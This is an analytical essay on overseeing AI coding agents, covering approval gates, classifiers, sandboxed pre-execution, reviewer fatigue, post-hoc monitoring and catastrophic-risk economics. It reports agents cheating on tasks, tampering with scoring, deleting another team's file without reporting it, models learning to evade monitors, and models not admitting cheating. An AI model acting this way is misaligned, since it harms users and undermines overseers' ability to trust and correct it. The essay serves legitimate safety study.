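If a person and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could have blocked it, they would have caught 943, or 89.6 per cent. That is little more than half a percentage point above the classifier alone. The person would have added so little because people caught only 5 per cent of the commands the classifier missed, compared with about 15 per cent of those it caught.

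The testers' block rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but testers who got through 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start.

At these catch rates, users spend a lot of time on approvals for each dangerous command they stop. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each request takes five seconds to read (both figures are invented), users who catch 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands answer about 7,350 requests for each one they stop, which takes around ten hours. At a 5 per cent catch rate, it takes about 28 hours.

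Anthropic ran this comparison and sells the product that did better. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a bad approval could not hurt them, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have helped them catch more. Routine approval by people seems to catch much less than its designers hoped. The exact size of the gap, 13.6 against 89 per cent, is less certain, and the test doesn't compare false alarms.

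Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The rates across all sessions also depend on how often each mode was flagged. If the safety systems had flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions, for example, the overall rate of serious harm would have been slightly higher in auto mode. Users also choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky work.

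### Ambiguous instructions

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse results for auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests for software maintenance in which the user's aim was clear but something else was not, such as which items to change, how many, or how risky the change was. The agent responded with 253 actions that altered something. The researchers judged whether the user had authorised each action, and 81 per cent of the unauthorised ones went ahead.

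Part of the gap arises because auto mode allows some types of action without running the classifier, on the assumption that they are low-risk, and more than a third of the actions were of these types. Among the 160 actions that the classifier checked, it still missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones.

Those two error rates mean the classifier blocked about 30 per cent of unauthorised actions and 32 per cent of authorised ones, so on these tasks a block was almost no evidence that the agent had overstepped. On Anthropic's samples, by contrast, an overeager action was about 200 times as likely to be blocked as an ordinary one.

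Ji and colleagues do not see the two results as contradictory, because they attribute the difference to the tasks. The ordinary actions in Anthropic's test were mostly easy to approve, whereas Ji and colleagues chose cases where it was unclear what the user had authorised. Changing the threshold would not help much in such cases, because blocking more actions would stop authorised and unauthorised ones at about the same rate. Asking the user, or getting more exact instructions from them, would help more. Auto mode's miss rate for a particular user depends on how often their requests are ambiguous, so neither 17 nor 81 per cent applies to everyone. Anthropic has also revised the classifier since the April 2026 test.

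It did so partly with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which designed artificial attacks on the gate. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the files and destinations involved, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. In a separate set of attacks, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught.

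### Judging the effect instead of the command

The classifier evaluates the text of a command, but the same command can do different things on different computers. A standard cleanup command may delete only temporary files in one project but delete the source code in another, depending on the project's configuration.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate called Caper, which first runs an agent's command in an isolated container with no network access and records its effects. A language model then compares those effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the container to its earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

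The researchers tested Caper and auto mode on 682 programming tasks, each designed so that the most obvious way to do it would cause harm. The coding agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, and both gates used the same OpenAI model as judge, so the auto mode results don't measure the performance of Anthropic's own classifier.

| | Tasks ending in harm | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' set-up, no approval | 19.7% | 57.4% |
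| Researchers' set-up, Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% |
| Claude Code, auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| Claude Code, Caper | 10.0% | 45.5% |

The fairest comparisons are within each set-up, since Claude Code differs from the researchers' own program in other ways. Caper led to less harm than the alternative in both set-ups. But in the researchers' set-up, it also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed safely by nearly nine percentage points, or about two fewer such tasks for every three harmful outcomes avoided.

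A second test separated the effect of the judge's caution from the effect of the information it had. It used pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, but the command ran a harmful program in one task and a harmless program in the other. When the judge saw only the conversation, 17.6 per cent of the harmful tasks still ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless ones. When it also saw the recorded effects, these rates fell to 7.8 and 1.0 per cent respectively.

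Caper's designers ran these tests, and ran each task only once. Their method also works only for effects that a computer can undo. Caper can't recall an email or a payment, so it has to keep the command off the network while testing it, and a program might behave differently once connected.

The tests also suggest that the choice of agent can matter more than the choice of gate. With no approval at all, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7 per cent of the 682 tasks, compared with 19.7 per cent for GLM-5.3-Flash. No gate reduced the rate of harm by as much as that 33-point difference.

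Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the agent in a web page or file, support the same conclusion. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 such attacks on three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with the gate off, only 0.09 per cent of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded, so the gate had very few left to stop. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a similar gate reduced the success rate from 19 to 5.8 per cent.

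### What the checks cost

Computing is a small part of the cost. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the typical approval took 3.2 seconds, and API charges came to about 1.9 cents per task, or about 15 cents for each harmful outcome that Caper avoided. Harm is much rarer in ordinary work than in tasks designed to cause it. If it were 100 times rarer and the gate still stopped the same share, avoiding one harmful outcome would cost about $15, still much less than the cost of losing a database.

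Anthropic says that for each action its classifier uses a small number of extra tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for text. In August 2026 Anthropic took on this cost for most individual and team subscribers, so they no longer have a financial reason to turn the classifier off.

Interruptions and lost work are larger drawbacks. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did when users approved each action. Business customers who adopted auto mode also proposed about 25 per cent more code changes, but this may be because the most active programmers adopted it first.

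At Gusto, a software company, about one session in ten included a block. This is weak evidence that the classifier is useful, although Anthropic presents it as support for that claim. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 26 checked actions has a 10 per cent chance of at least one block even if the agent never does anything dangerous. To judge the classifier, Gusto would need to know how many of the blocks were correct.

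Some users still check their riskiest work themselves. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode when working on live systems and verifies each action by hand. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. Manual checking makes sense if the engineer does it rarely enough to stay alert, but the August experiment suggests it would fail as a daily routine.

### A reviewer who gets tired

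An approval gate can limit the number of questions it asks by sending only doubtful actions to a person and allowing the rest. Asking more questions can make the system less safe only if people's judgement gets worse as the questions add up. Turan (2026) simulates that decline in *Oversight Has a Capacity*.

In Turan's model, the chance that a reviewer recognises a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

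The symbols are as follows:

- ℓ is the number of actions that the reviewer has been asked to check so far.
- C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of checks they can make before tiring.
- r_min is the lowest level to which their reliability can fall, which Turan sets at 0.2.

The reviewer is 100 per cent reliable for the first C checks, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each further check lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 60 per cent at the 45th check and reaches the floor at the 65th.

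Turan applied this to 125 difficult actions by coding agents, 83 of which Turan had personally labelled as needing approval or a block. A language model scored the risk of each action. The gate allowed those with low scores and sent the others to the simulated reviewer. Turan then varied the share it sent:

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the gate sends everything |
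|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending too few of an agent's actions for review lets dangerous ones through unseen, but sending too many wears out the reviewer. The safest share to send is therefore below 100 per cent, even if the reviewer's time costs nothing.

Sending an overloaded reviewer one more action is worthwhile only if that action is suspicious enough compared with those still to come. Suppose the reviewer is ten checks past capacity, is 80 per cent reliable, and has 20 more checks to make. An extra check now lowers the reliability of each later one by two percentage points. If a share d of the later actions is dangerous, the extra check causes 20 × 0.02 × d, or 0.4d, more misses on average. If the extra action has a probability q of being dangerous, checking it prevents 0.8q misses on average. Sending it is therefore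 worthwhile only if q is more than half of d, however rare dangerous actions are overall.

These results come from a simulation, as Turan says clearly. The peak follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan chose the rate rather than measuring it. The percentages also depend on a small set of deliberately hard cases. The labels are open to dispute too, since three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on which actions were dangerous.

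The August experiment supports the assumption that people get worse, but not that they start out perfect, since testers caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on. Reviewers this weak would miss far more than Turan's table suggests. A lighter load would also help them less, because they have less reliability to lose.

### Confident reviewers

Reviewers may not notice that their attention has slipped. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants found and fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 such tasks (39 per cent).

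When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether they had fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 per cent, but experience of working with AI agents made no difference.

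Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. David Rahman proposes keeping inspectors alert by planting fake violations. These numbers are small, but if vigilance really fades this quickly, an overseer would need to plant violations often.

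Short breaks and fewer questions can relieve reviewers' tiredness. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewers also gradually lose the skill they need to spot an agent's mistakes, because people who only approve its work get less practice at doing it themselves. Their proposals include rotating reviewers, designing deliberate pauses into the software and giving people work that preserves their skills. An overseer who counts only the minutes spent on each approval will leave out the money these measures cost.

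### Checking everything afterwards

OpenAI also uses AI to monitor the coding agents its staff use, but it reviews their actions afterwards instead of approving them beforehand. In 2026 this monitoring covered more than 99.9 per cent of the agents' traffic. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time. It received the whole record of a session, including the agent's written reasoning, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes.

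OpenAI's monitor reviews actions afterwards, so a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but does not stop anyone's work. It can therefore flag actions on weaker evidence than a gate could. It can also use the agent's reasoning and the results of its commands, which Anthropic's gate leaves out. But half an hour is far too late to stop a deletion or a leak, so the system audits nearly everything and prevents harm mainly by helping OpenAI correct its models and restrict what they can access.

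The monitor found agents working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no real case of an agent sabotaging its work or scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). The monitor caught every case that employees had reported independently, as well as others. This is encouraging, but the test is undemanding because employees report only what they notice.

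Using a model to monitor copies of itself is also risky, because if an agent did start to hide things, the monitor might have the same tendency. OpenAI reduces this risk by checking each session several times with different monitors, including older models. The remaining 0.1 per cent of traffic came mostly from unusual or local set-ups, so it isn't a random sample, and the rate of misconduct there could be quite different.

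### Do models behave better when they expect a check?

Agarwal and colleagues tried to discourage bad answers by changing the rewards during training. An overseer who deploys a finished model instead asks whether the model misbehaves less when told it may be caught.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) comes close to testing this. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts for cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The first set didn't mention cheating, the second told the model to solve the problem legitimately, and the third listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

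Cheating fell from 33.0 per cent of attempts under the first set of instructions to 8.5 per cent under the third. The drop is large, but it may not be deterrence, because the third set both announced a penalty and explained the rules better. The chance of detection also didn't vary. A cleaner test would keep the rules and the penalty fixed and change only the stated chance of a check, say from 1 to 10 to 100 per cent.

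The models also responded differently, so an overseer can't assume a warning that works on one will work on the next. Eight still passed exercises by cheating under the harshest instructions, and four cheated more than they had without those instructions. Some of the cheating shifted from one forbidden method to another, much as Indonesian officials facing an audit may have shifted from diverting materials to hiring relatives.

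Training a model against a monitor may make things worse. Mantas Mazeika of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety told IT Brew (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*) that models may learn during training that evading the monitor is the most efficient way to earn their reward. Human offenders also put effort into avoiding detection. A model that behaves well only when it detects a monitor will look safer in tests than in use.

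The overseer also can't save money by asking the agent what it did. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that how developers train a model, including training meant to make it behave well, substantially affects how it cheats.

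For now, it seems wiser to value a check on an AI agent by the harm it directly stops or helps repair, and to treat any deterrence as a bonus. The evidence supports relying on deterrence much more with people than with AI agents.

### How often current agents misbehave

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

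The table combines rates from Gray Swan's own page with others from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
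| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These residual rates count all cheating, including cheating a gate would have caught. Multiplying them by a classifier's miss rate would not give a reliable estimate of what gets through, because the kinds of cheating a model still commits may be the hardest to detect.

The lowest rates can also be misleading, because each is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in 20 per cent of its runs on one scenario, and never on the others, would score 0.8 per cent. For a user whose work resembled that scenario, the relevant rate would be 20 per cent.

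CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, gives much higher figures. IT Brew reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11 per cent, and Grok the highest, at 78 per cent. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) explains that the researchers plant a shortcut in every task, such as a file containing the answer, and don't expressly forbid the model to use it. Both the shortcuts and the lack of a rule should raise the rate. Results also vary widely with the type of work. An earlier Claude model, Fable 5.1, cheated in 5 per cent of some game tasks and in all tasks that involved writing reports or answering complex questions.

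To set a gate for a particular job, an overseer therefore needs a base rate measured on similar work, with similar instructions and opportunities to cheat. A published ranking can help in choosing an agent, but it can't supply the base rate for the threshold rule.

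## When does catastrophic harm change the answer?

Harm is catastrophic when it is so large or irreversible that nobody can repair it, compensate the victims or average it out over later cases, as with a reactor meltdown or an engineered epidemic. Comparing costs can still work for such harm, because the comparison can include very large numbers. Whether it works depends on who can pay, how often people take the risk and how much anyone knows about it.

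### How far the comparison goes

The overseer in the earlier example sees 100,000 acts a day, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose that one missed harmful act in 10,000 causes a catastrophe as bad as 100 million false alarms, and that the other misses do almost no harm. The average miss is then as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

| Policy | False alarms a day | Misses a day | Daily cost, in false alarms | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
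|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 97% |
| Strict standard of evidence | 999 | 10 | 100,999 | 31% |
| Looser standard of evidence | 9,990 | 1 | 19,990 | 3.6% |
| Stop everything | 99,900 | 0 | 99,900 | 0 |

The looser standard is now by far the best option, although it was hard to justify when the harm was ordinary. The strict standard is now slightly worse than banning the activity. When the harm is catastrophic, the comparison therefore supports far more caution.

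The policy still accepts a 3.6 per cent chance of catastrophe every year. A ban would catch one more harmful act a day but add 89,910 false alarms a day, which is worthwhile only if the catastrophe is at least as bad as about 899 million false alarms. Similarly, in the square-root result for detection costs, expected harm under the cheapest policy rose with the harm per act.

If the overseer accepts at most a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, the check can miss only one harmful act a year out of 36,500. The looser standard allows one miss in 100, so the check would have to be 365 times better.

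It may be easier to remove the dangerous option. If a laboratory stops keeping a lethal virus, for instance, a thief who gets past the guards can't release it. In the example, the looser standard would meet the limit, with no improvement in the check itself, if the overseer could reduce the chance that a miss causes a catastrophe from one in 10,000 to one in 3.65 million.

### Agents with too little to lose

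Penalties become less effective even before harm becomes catastrophic, because nobody can pay more than they own. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that people who can't pay for all the harm they might do may take too little care, or take up an activity whose risks outweigh its benefits. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

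The form of liability makes some difference. Suppose a factory could cause an accident costing $1 billion, and its owner has $100 million. A safety system costing $0.8 million a year would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1 to 0.5 per cent, preventing $5 million of expected harm a year. If the owner is liable for every accident, the system saves the owner only $0.5 million a year, because the owner can lose at most $100 million, so the owner won't buy it.

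Under a negligence rule, only owners who took too little care are liable. Buying the system would free the owner from an expected liability of $1 million, more than the system costs. Shavell shows that negligence rules generally give injurers with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care. But if this owner had less than $80 million, even a negligence rule would not give them enough incentive to buy the system.

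Insurance could make up the difference, but injurers with few assets have little reason to buy it. For a person with $30,000, seven tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for losses they would never have to bear. The state can make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can observe how careful their customers are and charge accordingly. If they can't, compulsory insurance may make matters worse, because a company that might pay for extra inspections with $200 million of its own at stake might not do so with $1 billion of cover.

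The state can also require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that both requirements can shut people out of worthwhile activities. For example, a chemical plant that could do millions of dollars of damage may have an expected cost of only $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude owners who could easily pay the expected cost.

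Another remedy is to extend liability to someone richer who can control the injurer, such as a parent company. This matters for AI agents, which own nothing that a court could take. Their developers and users have assets, but not enough to pay for a global catastrophe.

Safety rules imposed in advance don't depend on the injurer's wealth. But they are limited by what the overseer knows, and a firm that complies still doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so too many firms may enter the business. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, therefore favours using rules and liability together in many cases.

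This is roughly how societies behave. Shavell observes that they leave most everyday accidents to liability but regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. The argument for direct regulation is strongest for a catastrophe that would destroy everything, including the courts, because nobody would be left to collect damages.

### Repeated risks and ruin

A small yearly risk can become a large one over time. If the chance of catastrophe each year is p, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 3.6 per cent a year, the cumulative chance passes 50 per cent within 20 years. At 0.01 per cent a year, it is about 1 per cent after a century. But if 100 organisations each run a separate risk of 0.01 per cent a year, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe within a century is 63 per cent.

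An overseer can still compare costs when a risk recurs, by counting each year's risk among that year's costs. The mistake is to judge each decision separately and dismiss its risk as negligible. An organisation that does this every month may build up a large total risk without ever making a decision that looks dangerous.

Ruin makes this error more expensive because it also ends all later gains. Suppose an activity yields a benefit of 1 a year until a catastrophe ends it. If people discount future benefits at a rate of r a year, the activity is worth

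1 / (r + p)

With r at 1 per cent, the activity is worth 50 if p is also 1 per cent, and about 91 if p is 0.1 per cent. It would be worth giving up 45 per cent of the benefit every year to get the lower risk. An overseer who counted only the current year's benefit would give up less than 1 per cent. Comparing costs can still give the right answer if the cost of a catastrophe includes the future benefits it destroys.

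Some people object more fundamentally that averages are the wrong guide when there is only one chance. Suppose a bet has a 90 per cent chance of tripling your wealth and otherwise takes all of it. Each round multiplies average wealth by 2.7, so after 20 rounds the average is more than 400 million times what you started with, but there is an 88 per cent chance that you have nothing.

An insurer can make thousands of small, unrelated bets and expect a result close to the average, but a society that stakes everything on one bet can't. Someone risk-averse enough would refuse that bet, but allowing for risk aversion creates a different problem when the possible losses have no clear limit.

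### One flaw, many failures

Adding checks does less to prevent a catastrophe when the checks tend to miss the same harmful acts. If three checks each miss 1 per cent of harmful acts, and their misses are unrelated, only one act in a million gets past all three. But if one harmful act in 1,000 uses a disguise that none of the checks can recognise, at least a thousand times as many get through.

Testing each check separately wouldn't show whether they miss the same acts, since each would still miss about 1 per cent either way. The overseer has to test them together, using acts designed to defeat the whole system. In Anthropic's comparison of people with its classifier, the two had a mild tendency to miss the same commands.

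Shared flaws also cause failures to cluster. Suppose a repair team can undo 20 misses a day before they do lasting damage. The team can undo all of 365 misses spread evenly over a year, but only 20 if a single flaw causes all 365 on the same day. The yearly miss rate is the same in both cases, so an overseer who watches only that rate won't notice the danger. Copies of one AI model are likely to share weaknesses, so this is a particular concern when an organisation uses many copies at once.

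### What a clean record can prove

An overseer who has seen no catastrophe in n trials has good reason to doubt that the rate per trial is above about 3/n, but can't rule out a lower one. If each trial has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n.

Thirty years without a catastrophe are consistent with a yearly risk of almost 10 per cent. An overseer relying on experience alone would need 30,000 years without one to show that the risk was below 0.01 per cent a year. A gate would need to catch about 110,000 harmful test acts in a row to show that it missed fewer than one in 36,500, and even then the result would apply only to acts similar to those in the test.

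This matters because the best policy can depend on a rate that nobody can measure. In the main example, the catastrophe is as bad as 100 million false alarms, and the overseer needs to know how often a miss causes one:

| Chance that a miss causes a catastrophe | Average cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | Stop everything |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | Looser standard |
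| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | Strict standard |

Under the looser standard, 3,000 misses would take about eight years to accumulate. If none caused a catastrophe, that would barely be enough to rule out the top row.

The overseer can often estimate the risk of catastrophe sooner by measuring how often each step leading to it occurs. If a catastrophe requires the monitor to miss unsafe behaviour, then an alarm to break, then a shutdown to fail, each of these failures may be common enough to measure. Near misses also help because they are more common than catastrophes. But multiplying the separate rates assumes that the failures are unrelated, and a flaw that causes several of them together would make the estimated risk far too low.

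### The dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) presents a result about estimating rare disasters, which Weitzman called the dismal theorem. It gives conditions under which the possibility of extreme losses dominates the comparison of costs, however much data people have collected.

Weitzman compares the present with a future about two centuries away. The symbols are as follows:

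- C is consumption in the future, with today's consumption set at 1.
- η measures aversion to risk. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), so it is worth more when people are poorer.
- β is the weight people give to the future compared with the present.
- μ and s are the mean and the spread (standard deviation) of ln C, the logarithm of future consumption.

The amount people should give up now for one certain extra unit in the future is the average of βC^(−η). If ln C follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with known mean and spread, this amount is

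β exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

which is finite. The trouble starts when people don't know s and have to estimate it from past observations. They must then allow for the possibility that the true spread is much larger than it looks. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fatter tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely.

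In these tails, the probability of a fall of x in ln C shrinks roughly as a power of x, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially, as e^(ηx). Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so the average value of that extra unit is infinite. More observations make the probability shrink faster, but no finite number of them makes the average finite.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

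- Aversion to risk never falls towards zero, however poor people become, so the value of an extra unit of consumption has no upper limit.
- People don't know the spread, and what they believed before seeing the data doesn't make very large spreads improbable enough to ignore.
- They have only a finite number of observations.
- Nothing they know puts a limit on the total loss.

Weitzman keeps the average finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation dies, so he doesn't conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. He derives this minimum from the value of keeping civilisation alive, which resembles the "value of a statistical life", the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death. Under the formal theorem, the average grows without limit as the value of civilisation does.

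The result is finite for any particular value, but it depends heavily on which one is chosen. In one of Weitzman's examples, civilisation is worth 1,000 times current consumption and η is 2. People should then be willing to give up 83 per cent of consumption to remove a 0.5 per cent chance of its destruction. The other rows use the same formula:

| Value of civilisation, as a multiple of consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up |
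|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these rows. Weitzman argues that anyone who leaves extreme outcomes out of a comparison should have to explain why they don't matter, but he also worries that the principle could "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally.

Weitzman thinks some threats deserve more of this concern than others. Astronomers know a good deal about the orbits of asteroids and how often large ones have hit the Earth, so the probability of an impact, which is small, is fairly well known. We have no similar record of what happens when greenhouse gases are emitted at the present rate.

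### How much the extremes matter

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain threats don't meet. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, added that if an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is one in 10^1,000,000. But real societies accept tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

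Fat tails alone aren't enough for the theorem either. Nordhaus considers a simpler model in which the probability of very low consumption falls in proportion to consumption raised to the power k. The average value of an extra unit of consumption is then infinite only if η is at least k + 1.

To estimate k, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most estimates were between about 2.3 and 4.5. If k is 3, η would have to be at least 4, which Nordhaus considers a higher level of risk aversion than people normally have.

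These data are less reassuring about global disasters than about national ones. Liberia's output per person fell by 89 per cent between 1984 and 1994, but most of the world could still trade and send aid. After a global catastrophe, there would be no outside world to do this. The data also can't include a case of human extinction, so using them to estimate its probability requires the kind of extrapolation that Weitzman distrusts.

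Nordhaus's observation that the theorem contains no policies is more useful to an overseer. A disaster can dominate the average without affecting the best decision if no one can change its probability. An overseer therefore needs to know how much a check reduces the risk, as well as how bad the outcome would be.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, also rejects the idea that an extra unit of consumption can be infinitely valuable. Starvation makes food extremely valuable, but its value still has a limit. With any such limit, the average value of an extra unit is finite even if the tails are fat, and fat tails don't always justify more spending than thin ones.

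Pindyck compares two distributions for global warming. Both give about a 10 per cent chance of warming above 4.5°C, but the chance of exceeding 20°C is about 1 in 22,000 with the thin tail and 1 in 60 with the fat one. Warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, a deliberately severe assumption. The table follows from Pindyck's formulas with η at 2. It shows the average value of an extra unit of consumption, depending on where that value stops rising:

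| Warming at which the value stops rising | Consumption lost by then | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 20°C | 95% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 50°C | 98% | 13.0 | 39.3 |
| Never | | 13.0 | Infinite |

The top row supports Pindyck, since the thin tail gives the higher value there. But the fat-tail column also supports Weitzman, because even though a limit removes the infinity, the answer still doubles or halves depending on the limit chosen, and nobody knows the right one. With the thin tail, the limit makes almost no difference once it is high enough.

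In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replies that the basic idea doesn't depend on the particular mathematics. Nordhaus criticises the type of utility function (the formula that turns consumption into well-being) used in the theorem, but his own climate models use the same type. Weitzman takes this as further evidence that the models' results depend on doubtful assumptions about extremes.

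The infinity seems to be a product of the model and is a poor reason to spend without limit, but the sensitivity to unknown extremes is a real problem. Nordhaus suggests a way to look for it, using the example of how far from a fault line people should be allowed to build. Planners could work out the best distance considering only earthquakes expected once a century, then include those expected once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years, and so on. If the best distance soon stops growing, the rarest events don't matter much, but if it keeps growing, the calculation can't identify a best distance.

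An overseer can apply the same test to a gate by gradually including rarer and worse outcomes and checking whether the best policy stops changing. If it never does, more precise arithmetic won't help, and limiting the possible damage directly becomes more attractive.

### A fixed limit or a price?

An overseer worried about catastrophe may prefer to set a fixed limit on dangerous acts rather than charge for them. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares these two approaches. A price lets agents decide how much harm to avoid, while a limit fixes the amount. If the overseer knew everyone's costs, it could get the same result either way. Without that knowledge, it can't be sure how much harm will occur under a price or how much compliance will cost under a limit.

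In Weitzman's approximation, the advantage of a price over a limit is

σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

The symbols are as follows:

- σ² measures how uncertain the overseer is about the cost of avoiding one more harmful act.
- c is how quickly that cost rises as agents avoid more of them.
- b is how quickly the damage from one more harmful act rises as there are more of them.

A limit is better when b is greater than c. For example, a lake might be able to absorb 100 tonnes of waste a year, but lose all its fish if it receives much more. A fee intended to keep waste at 100 tonnes might lead to 90 or 110, depending on the factories' costs. The extra 10 tonnes could kill the fish, so a limit is safer.

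Catastrophic harm doesn't automatically require a limit under this test. In the example of 100,000 acts, every miss has the same one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The 300th miss of the year is no more dangerous than the third, so b is zero and, under the formula, a price is better than a limit. That price would treat each miss as equivalent to 10,000 false alarms.

The formula assumes that agents can pay this price and that the overseer can charge it for every miss, whether or not a catastrophe follows. If the overseer could charge only after a catastrophe, the price would have to be 10,000 times higher, and probably nobody could pay it. Catastrophic harm is therefore a reason to set a limit mainly when damage rises steeply beyond some point, or when the overseer can't collect the right price.

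### Several catastrophes at once

Societies face more than one possible catastrophe, and if they judge each separately, they can end up willing to spend more than they have. Pindyck imagines 12 threats, each of which people would pay 10 per cent of GDP to avoid if it were the only one, which adds up to 120 per cent of GDP.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, work out how to choose. Let w be the share of consumption that people would permanently give up to avert one catastrophe, while all the others remain possible. For η above 1, they convert each w into a benefit

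B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1

These benefits, unlike the shares, can be added across catastrophes. With η at 2, a share of 10 per cent gives a benefit of 0.111. Eliminating 12 such threats has a total benefit of 1.333, so the most people should pay to eliminate them all is 57 per cent of consumption.

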